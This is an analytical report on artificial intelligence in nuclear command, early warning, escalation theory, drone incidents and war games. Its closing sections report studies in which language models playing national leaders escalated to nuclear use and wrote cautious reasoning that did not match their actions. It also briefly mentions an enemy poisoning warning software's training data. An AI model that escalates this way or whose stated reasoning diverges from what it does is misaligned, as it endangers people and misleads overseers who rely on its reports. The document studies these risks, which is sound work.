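Better filtering software could help here too. If it cut false alarms to 1 day in 10,000 without missing more attacks, an alarm in a crisis would be right 91 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. France, Britain and the United States have argued that AI could benefit nuclear command systems, and this is a plausible example, but such an improvement would be hard to verify. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that nuclear command offers little training data, so software that performs well in simulations may struggle in real operations. Test launches and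 space rockets partly make up for this by providing real examples of missile flight. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the software ignores a particular threat.

### Perimeter

Perimeter is a Soviet system for retaliating even if a nuclear attack kills the country's leaders or cuts their communications. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985, and Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, it was designed to operate in this order:

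1. The leadership activates the system during a crisis, which gives advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shaking ground and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff. If it can, authority stays there.
4. If explosions have occurred and the links are dead, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
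5. If they decide to act, they launch special rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Sources disagree most about the fourth step. Hoffman and Yarynich say Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version but chose to keep people in the bunker. In interviews for a Pentagon-funded study in the 1990s, some former Soviet officials described a system that could launch without anyone's approval, while others said the military had rejected it. Yarynich's account is more detailed, and he knew the system from his work, but no outsider has inspected the system.

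The system's present state is also unclear. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but this does not establish whether Russia has changed the system's sensors or the role of its officers.

Even if people remain, they may not be able to check much. The officers would be underground with sensor readings and dead telephone lines, and their leaders would already have given permission. The officers might have full authority to refuse but no way to tell whether the country was under attack or had suffered one explosion and a communications failure.

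Supporters argue that Perimeter makes a hasty launch less likely. A leader who receives a warning may fear that if he waits, the attack will destroy his ability to retaliate. With Perimeter active, he can wait to see whether any warheads explode, because retaliation will follow even if he dies. A false alarm like the one in 1983 would then pass without a launch.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly have deterred an American attack. The secrecy does not refute the supporters' argument that Perimeter reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch quickly, since only those leaders had to know about it. A bigger problem for the argument is that the Soviet Union could still launch on warning, so a leader who doubted that Perimeter would survive had a reason to hurry.

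From the 1960s until 1991, the United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but crews had to fire them. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript with two former US arms control officials, introduces the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. One likely reason is that the United States keeps more of its force on submarines, which can wait for orders and are very hard to destroy in a first strike.

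### Software at US Strategic Command

US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, openly promotes AI. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes two heads of the command. In October 2024, the commander at the time said that AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage" and mentioned better integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities. In March 2026, his successor said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret "vast data streams".

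Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, gave a more modest account in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They said that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in ordinary planning, intelligence and office work, but that progress was continuing in areas such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. Both accounts could be right, because Strategic Command could use AI every day to sort data without using it to assess an attack. The commanders' phrases do not show which decisions depend on the software, and the commanders had a reason to sound enthusiastic, since the Pentagon wants an "AI-first" workforce.

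Kimball is concerned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of the nuclear plans as well as the final decisions. Planners choose targets and weapons long before a crisis, when they have time to check the software's suggestions. A mistake they miss could remain in a plan for years, like the old label on the school in Minab, and a president with ten minutes to choose between options would have no chance of finding it.

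The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes software that tries to predict missile launches. Military planners call operations before a launch "left of launch", because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. They can include cyberattacks or other measures to stop the missile from launching. The magazine uses government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the kind of AI used to find targets in Iran is moving into this work.

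The article is a polemic, but it identifies a real difference between evidence that a missile has been launched and evidence that one will be. A missile in flight gives off heat and appears on radar, so a second sensor can confirm or contradict the alarm within minutes. A prediction of a launch might rest on lorries leaving a base or a change in radio traffic, both of which also happen in exercises. If a government attacked the missiles because of a mistaken prediction, it might never learn of the mistake.

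### Planning agents at the theatre commands

In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a set of AI agents for military planning. Thunderforge was to start with the theatre commands that direct all US forces in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The agents draft possible courses of action, look for weaknesses in them and run simulations to compare them. Officers choose a plan and can change it.

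Thunderforge can influence whether a war widens, although it is not a nuclear command system and the announcement did not give it authority to order anything. Commanders usually choose from the options their staff present. Suppose Thunderforge drafts three plans for breaking a blockade, and all three include strikes on radars on the enemy's mainland. The commander can reject each plan but may not notice that there was a fourth option without such strikes. To guard against this, a second team could draft its own plans without seeing the agents' work, though this would use up some of the time the agents are supposed to save.

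### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a planned American defence against missiles of all kinds. It would connect existing ground-based interceptors with new missile-tracking satellites and interceptors in orbit. Some of the orbital interceptors would hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, while its engine is still burning. The missile is bright and slow then, and has not yet released warheads or decoys.

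Intercepting a missile while its engine is still burning requires much faster decisions than nuclear retaliation. Suppose the engine burns for 180 seconds. If software needs 45 seconds to establish the missile's course and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it, 15 seconds remain for the decision to fire. A trained officer might press a button in that time but could not investigate a doubtful reading. In practice, an intercept at this stage requires either automatic fire or advance permission for particular areas and times.

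A mistaken interception is far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch, and if there is no missile at all, it may only waste an interceptor. This is a good reason to accept more automation in defence. But destroying another country's space rocket could cause a crisis, especially if it had a crew. Countries launched more than 300 rockets into orbit in 2025, and many looked like long-range missiles in their first minutes. Most governments announce these launches in advance, so software could check each rocket against a list. As the Norwegian rocket showed, the notice has to reach the people or programs that need it.

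The new tracking satellites could also improve nuclear warning, because they would follow a missile after its engine stops. But if the defence and the warning centre rely on the same satellites and software, a single error could both trigger an interceptor launch and convince the president that an attack was under way. Staff might then take the launch as confirmation of the attack.

### Russia and China

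Less is known about automation in Russia and China. Russia has replaced the Oko satellites with a newer series, launched since 2015, and built new warning radars around its borders. It has also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean with a nuclear warhead. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so Poseidon must navigate largely by itself after a person orders its launch. It is not clear whether Russia could call it back.

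China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, so it did not need to decide within minutes whether to launch. It has since built infrared warning satellites and large radars, and the Pentagon believes it is developing the ability to launch on warning. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon estimated that the satellites could detect a missile within 90 seconds and that a command centre could receive the alert within three to four minutes. These are a rival's estimates of warning speed and do not show who would make the launch decision.

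The security researcher Lora Saalman wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Outsiders know much more about China's sensors than about how Chinese officers use the results, because they can photograph a new radar but not the software behind it.

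### Commitments before 2026

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. France and Britain have made a similar commitment. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time China had publicly agreed with the United States on this point. The Biden–Xi wording is narrower than the 2022 review's because it covers the decision but not the information behind it.

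In 2023, members of Congress proposed a law to prohibit the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon by autonomous AI without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it. The defence law of December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the authentication of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". This policy protects the final stage, when crews receive and execute an order, but sets no standard for the warning that led to the order.

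The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands "human control and oversight" over the systems used for nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

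The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the issue among themselves first. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the text ignored risks outside nuclear command systems and differences in how states run those systems. The nuclear-armed states declined to accept a standard for the whole command system, but their votes do not mean that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons.

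The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Its delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

### What governments agreed in 2026

The main review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus (*U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026) and failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, 2026). In October, India told the United Nations that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", a principle it supports although it abstained on the resolution (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal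 No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) traced the statement on nuclear war to a 1985 pledge by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. His summary of the leaders' commitments includes none on AI.

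The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had reached a separate understanding on military AI. He described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

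Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" is a weaker requirement than having control. The American air campaign against Iran would have met that requirement, because people ordered the campaign and approved its targets. The attack on the school in Minab is therefore compatible with the understanding, no matter how little anyone checked the target.

At a UN conference in December, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons, and specifically mentioned early warning systems, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

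### Whether the commitments cover advice

The commitments agree on the launch decision but differ considerably on the warnings and recommendations that lead to it:

| Commitment | Human decision on launch | Human control of warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of 2022, and France and Britain | Yes | Yes, for actions "critical to informing" the decision |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned |
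| US law of December 2024 | Yes, in carrying out the president's decision | Authentication of orders only |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Yes | Yes, across the command system, but not binding |
| India, October 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as described by Bessent | Yes, for "major" operations | Unclear |

The narrow commitments are still useful because they rule out a fully automatic version of Perimeter, and governments can agree to them without revealing how their warning systems work. But a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement. The American, French and British wording could cover such a case, but it does not specify how much a person must be able to check, so an officer who reads out a computer's assessment without seeing the data behind it is still involved in informing the decision.

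In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that the United States and China agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words for different levels of automation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

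A definition that covered advice could require specific steps, such as having a person examine the readings of two independent sensors before anyone recommends a launch. Each state could adopt such a rule on its own and practise it in exercises. Verifying that the other side followed it would be much harder, because it would require access to some of that state's most secret rooms and software.

Governments could also give people more time to decide whether to launch. India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Storing warheads apart from missiles, for example, would extend the time for a decision from minutes to hours or days, long enough for a false alarm to become obvious. Critics reply that in a crisis each side would hurry to put the warheads back, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike.

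## Theories and war games about escalation

The race to put warheads back on missiles is an example of a problem that economists and strategists have studied since the 1950s. A state that fears a surprise attack has a reason to strike first, and this gives its rival more to fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could get caught in this cycle. Later writers have described three ways automation could make the problem worse. Sensors may expose forces that used to be hidden, machines may react to each other faster than people can intervene, and a government may misread an attack that nobody on the other side chose. The last two would lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a state's actions escalate a conflict without the state intending or foreseeing it.

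Nuclear-armed states have never fought each other with large automated forces, so the evidence comes from theory, analogies, a few drone incidents, and war games.

### The fear of being attacked first

Schelling's problem can be illustrated with invented numbers. A government thinks a war would do it 20 units of harm if it strikes first and 50 if the enemy does, while peace would do it none. The expected harm from waiting is 50 multiplied by the probability of an enemy attack, so the government does better to strike first if it thinks an attack is more than 40 per cent likely (20 ÷ 50).

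If new sensors let the enemy find most of the government's missiles, the enemy could destroy them in a first strike and then dictate terms. The government's loss from being struck therefore rises to 100, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent (20 ÷ 100), although the government's aims have not changed.

Schelling was particularly interested in a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear adds to the other's. Suppose neither government knows how much the other would lose in a first strike, and each treats every value from 10 to 60 as equally likely. Both start by putting the chance of attack at 25 per cent. Each then calculates what share of possible opponents would strike if they were equally afraid, and adopts that share as its new estimate.

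| Round of reasoning | Estimate if being struck costs 50 | Estimate if being struck costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, an opponent that fears a 25 per cent chance of attack expects to lose 25 by waiting. It will strike if it would lose less than 25 by striking first, which is the case for 30 per cent of the range of possible losses from 10 to 60. This fear grows until both sides expect war if their forces are exposed, but fades if their forces are hidden. It also fades with exposed forces if both governments start at 15 per cent.

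In the model, governments can only strike or wait. Real governments can also telephone each other, disperse their missiles or accept a risk they dislike, so the numbers indicate the direction in which governments are pressured, not what they will do.

A government loses less by striking first than by being struck only because its strike destroys some of the enemy's weapons. If the strike destroyed none, the government would lose 50 either way and would never gain by striking first. The university lecture notes *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* express this by multiplying the two sides' penalties for striking second. If one penalty is zero, the product is zero, so one side's well-hidden submarines can reassure both governments. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wrote that a force able to survive an attack was perhaps the most important requirement.

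### Hunting for mobile missiles and submarines

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that nuclear forces are getting harder to protect against counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. States have traditionally protected these weapons by putting them in concrete silos or by hiding them. According to the paper, accurate warheads have made silos less effective, and remote sensing has made weapons harder to hide.

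Mobile launchers have long been safe partly because analysts could not search all the images in time. A forum post called *AI and ISR* compares the search to looking for Wally in every book ever printed, then learning that he has already moved. Image-recognition software can do much of this searching, but an attacker also needs a recent position for the launcher.

Suppose one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, and the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. If the last picture of the launcher is 30 minutes old when the warhead arrives, the launcher could be up to 20 kilometres away, and the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover the whole circle. If the picture is 10 minutes old, 8 are enough. Fewer would be needed if the launcher has to stay on roads. But many missiles take longer than 10 minutes to arrive, so the attacker would have to fire from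 nearby or correct the warhead's course in flight.

The attacker must also repeat this success against every launcher. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the results are independent, it has an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three survive. If the chance for each launcher is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to 61 per cent. However, failures may not be independent, since one good camouflage method could save many launchers at once.

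Mobile missile launchers have historically been hard to find and destroy. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's own survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors and software have improved greatly since then, but so has the equipment for deceiving them. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the American research institute FPRI, treats mobile missiles and the methods for hunting them as systems that evolve in response to each other.

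Specialists disagree about whether ways of finding and striking forces are improving faster than ways of protecting them. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a research proposal, describes two camps. One believes that better sensors and more accurate missiles will inevitably make forces harder to protect. The other believes that even a small arsenal can survive if its owner invests sensibly. For instance, an owner with 50 launchers might build 200 decoys, so that an attacker would have to hit 250 objects instead of 50. The second view has more historical support. The first has some support from software that can now search much more imagery, though nobody outside government can test how well it finds hidden launchers.

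A government that cannot inspect its rival's software has to guess what it can do. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND studied this problem with a group of experts in 2018. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), the group worried that faster analysis and more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable and lead them to take drastic steps. These might include building more missiles or preparing to launch on warning. Countries might take such steps even if the sensors could not actually find all their forces.

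Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal. This might limit the damage if war came, but a rival would also lose more if it were struck, so it would take less fear of an attack to make striking first its better option. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, considers other responses in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). Nuclear-armed states could strengthen deterrence, rely more on defences, or negotiate to keep each other's retaliatory forces viable. In Schelling's terms, negotiation makes sense because each side benefits when the other does not feel exposed.

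### When sensing calms a crisis

Satellites that expose a missile can also show that it is not about to be launched, which reduces the estimated probability of attack. Suppose a government without good sensors puts that probability at 30 per cent, 10 points below its threshold of 40 per cent. New satellites on both sides lower its threshold to 20 per cent, but they also show the enemy's launchers parked in their garages, so its estimate falls to 5 per cent. The estimate is now 15 points below the threshold, so the sensors have made war less likely.

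American politicians had warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but in 1961 pictures from the first US spy satellites helped intelligence agencies conclude that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Later arms treaties relied on satellites to check compliance, which neither side would have accepted if the satellites had been used only to find targets.

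Sensors calm a crisis only when the other side is not preparing to attack. In early 2022 American satellites watched Russian forces gather around Ukraine, and Washington published what it knew, but Russia still invaded. This argument is harder to apply when a frightened state drives its launchers out of their garages to protect them. Within minutes its rival sees them leave, and may take this for preparation to attack. If the rival still puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, but the threshold above which it does better by striking first has fallen to 20, it is better off striking.

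Sensors can calm or worsen a crisis, depending on what they show and whether the state being watched has somewhere safe to put its weapons. A state with submarines that its rival cannot find can leave its land-based launchers where they are.

### Interaction at machine speed

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which two states have placed swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that waits for orders may be destroyed before they arrive, so each swarm's software has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or possibly by shooting back. A sudden manoeuvre, a malfunction or a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could start the fighting.

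Paul Scharre, who used to work on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, calls this a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018), after the stock market's "flash crash". On 6 May 2010, according to American regulators, a fund company used a program to sell a large number of share-index contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

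Altmann and Sauer also mention an out-of-print biology textbook whose price reached $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price just below the other seller's, while the other's program set its price about 27 per cent above the first. Both programs were working properly, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent per round. At that rate, a price of $100 reaches $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. At one round a day this takes more than seven weeks, which gave people plenty of time to notice, but at a hundred rounds a second it would take about half a second.

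The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

Two rival swarms would have both properties, with the added difficulty that nobody designed them as a single system. Each army can test its own software, but not against the enemy's, which is secret. No one has the authority to pause both armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

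The comparison with financial markets is weaker in other respects. The trading programs already had permission to trade, but a swarm can return fire only if someone has authorized it in advance. Small drones also run out of ammunition and battery power. A clash between them might last 40 seconds and leave both governments hours to decide how to respond. However, soldiers' deaths are irreversible, whereas exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades of May 2010.

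No war has started this way. The nearest documented event was probably in 2003, when an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. That incident involved one automated system, one pilot and one exchange, and nobody had a reason to continue because both were on the same side.

To limit escalation, a commander could restrict return fire to the drones that fired first, forbid a swarm to cross a border without a new order, or make permission to shoot expire after a few minutes. States could also agree to keep their swarms apart, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules for warships operating near each other. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would accept limits on swarms, because it would lose too much military capability. Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions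 to machines, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

Altmann and Sauer accept that a swarm would not set off this kind of exchange with an enemy that has no autonomous weapons.

### Whose intention an automated attack expresses

When a pilot bombs a ship, the target's government can usually assume that somebody ordered the attack. An autonomous drone's attack may result from an order given that morning, a rule that a programmer wrote a year earlier, or a fault, and the target's government cannot tell which from the explosion alone.

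In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course, and Russia said it had no targets in Poland. The drones followed programmed routes and did not choose their own targets, yet the governments still disagreed about whether anyone had meant to send them there.

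Explaining afterwards that an attack was an accident may not help, because a government that ordered an attack can also blame its software. Suppose one in five such attacks is an accident. Every government responsible for an accident says it was one, but half of those that attacked on purpose also claim it was an accident. Then only a third of the attacks that governments call accidents are accidents (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

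Altmann and Sauer propose a "glass box" that could make such claims easier to check. It would securely record the data exchanged between a weapon and its operators, and a state accused of using autonomous weapons illegally would hand over the encrypted records. The same records could show that nobody ordered an attack, but perhaps only days later, and only if the state agreed to share them with outsiders.

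Misread signals can also prolong a crisis. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach mentions a warning that autonomous systems might exploit a tactical opening and miss a signal of de-escalation. If a captain slows his ship to show that he is not attacking, a human opponent may understand, but software that tracks speed and distance may register only an easier target.

Governments might use this uncertainty deliberately. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, cites experiments that he attributes to Schwartz and Horowitz. The experiments suggest that people find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system backs it, because the leader has less chance to back down. A leader who wants the enemy to retreat might therefore reduce human control, as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel, but the tactic fails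 badly if both sides use it.

### Real drone shootdowns

A drone can be shot down without killing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due to begin because it might have killed about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said that an American patrol aircraft with 35 people on board had been flying nearby and that his forces had chosen not to shoot at it. If both accounts are true, leaders on both sides treated shooting down a drone as less serious than shooting down a crewed aircraft.

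Other losses fit this pattern. A Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, and the Reaper crashed. The United States protested and released video of the incident but did not retaliate with force. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found in experimental war games that players responded less aggressively to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

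But governments sometimes choose not to retaliate even when a crew is killed. North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft in April 1969, killing all 31 people on board, and President Nixon decided against a strike. So American restraint in 2019 does not prove that the absence of a crew made the difference, although Trump said it did.

A drone can also start a chain of events that soon involves people. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria. Israeli jets then attacked the base that had controlled it, Syrian air defences brought down one of the jets, and Israel struck a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets in response. The violence escalated several times within hours before the governments stopped.

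Another drawback, Altmann and Sauer argue, is that uncrewed systems lower the political risk of using force, so leaders may send them on missions they would not give to a pilot. If drones halve the chance that an incident escalates but triple the number of incidents, the expected number of escalations rises by 50 per cent. Nobody has good figures for either effect. The shootdowns support a narrower claim, that leaders who want to stop find it easier to do so after losing a drone.

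### RAND's game with automated forces

RAND researchers combined several of these problems in a war game. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional confrontation in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies. Human players commanded forces that included many autonomous systems, and could decide how much autonomy to give those systems.

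The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Players also switched systems to more automatic modes to signal resolve. A system switched this way is ready to fire because people intended it to be, but it may then fire shots they did not intend.

The researchers also concluded that crewed systems may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. If a government can easily accept the loss of a drone, as in the Global Hawk case, a drone on patrol does little to convince an enemy that attacking it would mean war.

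This was a single game, so it shows that experienced people can escalate in this way, but not how often they would. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios and suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems had hit friendly or civilian targets. Many other games with automated forces address questions other than escalation. For example, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) tested how robotic combat vehicles would perform in fights between companies of soldiers.

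### Language models as national leaders

Since 2023 researchers have also replaced the human players with language models, which can play hundreds of games at little cost. In an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), each model played eight fictional countries at once for 14 turns. The countries chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each game began either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

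Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five language models tested in war games escalated in ways that were difficult to predict, and that some games ended in nuclear use. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful as history.

It had no human players for comparison, but a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did. They gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and asked language models to simulate how teams of similar experts would respond. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

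Payne's own study is the most detailed so far. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both players went through the same steps at the same time:

1. They assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility.
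2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced what they intended to do.
4. They privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

The players picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. They saw a description of each action but not the number that the program used to score it. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the player who had chosen it learned that this was an accident.

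| Highest level reached, share of each model's games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a nuclear signal | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Much of the press coverage repeated a figure of 95 per cent, but not always for the same thing. Payne uses it both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signals and threats. Both uses can be correct, since each can describe 20 of the 21 games. The share of individual players that used tactical nuclear weapons at some point was lower, at about three quarters.

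All-out attacks were rare, and only one of the three was deliberate. Gemini chose it in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's accident rule escalated into an all-out attack. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns before choosing several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The program turned these into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and Gemini, the opponent, could not know that GPT-5.2 had not ordered it. Accidents of some kind happened in 86 per cent of the games, and some players tried to benefit from theirs by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

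Threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak escalation was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its median peak escalation was between threatening cities and a final nuclear warning. If deadlines had made no difference, a split in wins this lopsided would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. But the deadline scenarios also had different stakes, such as the survival of the regime, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stakes.

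The models' written reasoning did not reliably predict their actions. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and in the same turn threatened the enemy's cities. An officer reading such an analysis might find the caution reassuring and pay less attention to the recommendation.

### Whether the model or the game causes the escalation

Payne's rules and prompts reward escalation. A player who backs down while the opponent presses on loses territory, and civilian deaths do not count in the score. In the first-strike scenario, players read that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that allies will defect from a leader who appears weak. A sensible human player who wanted to win might avoid concessions too.

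In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The crisis ended without war, and it did so again after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that country was given an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

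League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. They suggest that the goals may have caused the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts, which contain a lot about coercion and deterrence and much less about de-escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both 2024 studies, suspects something similar. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a Cold War general famous for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

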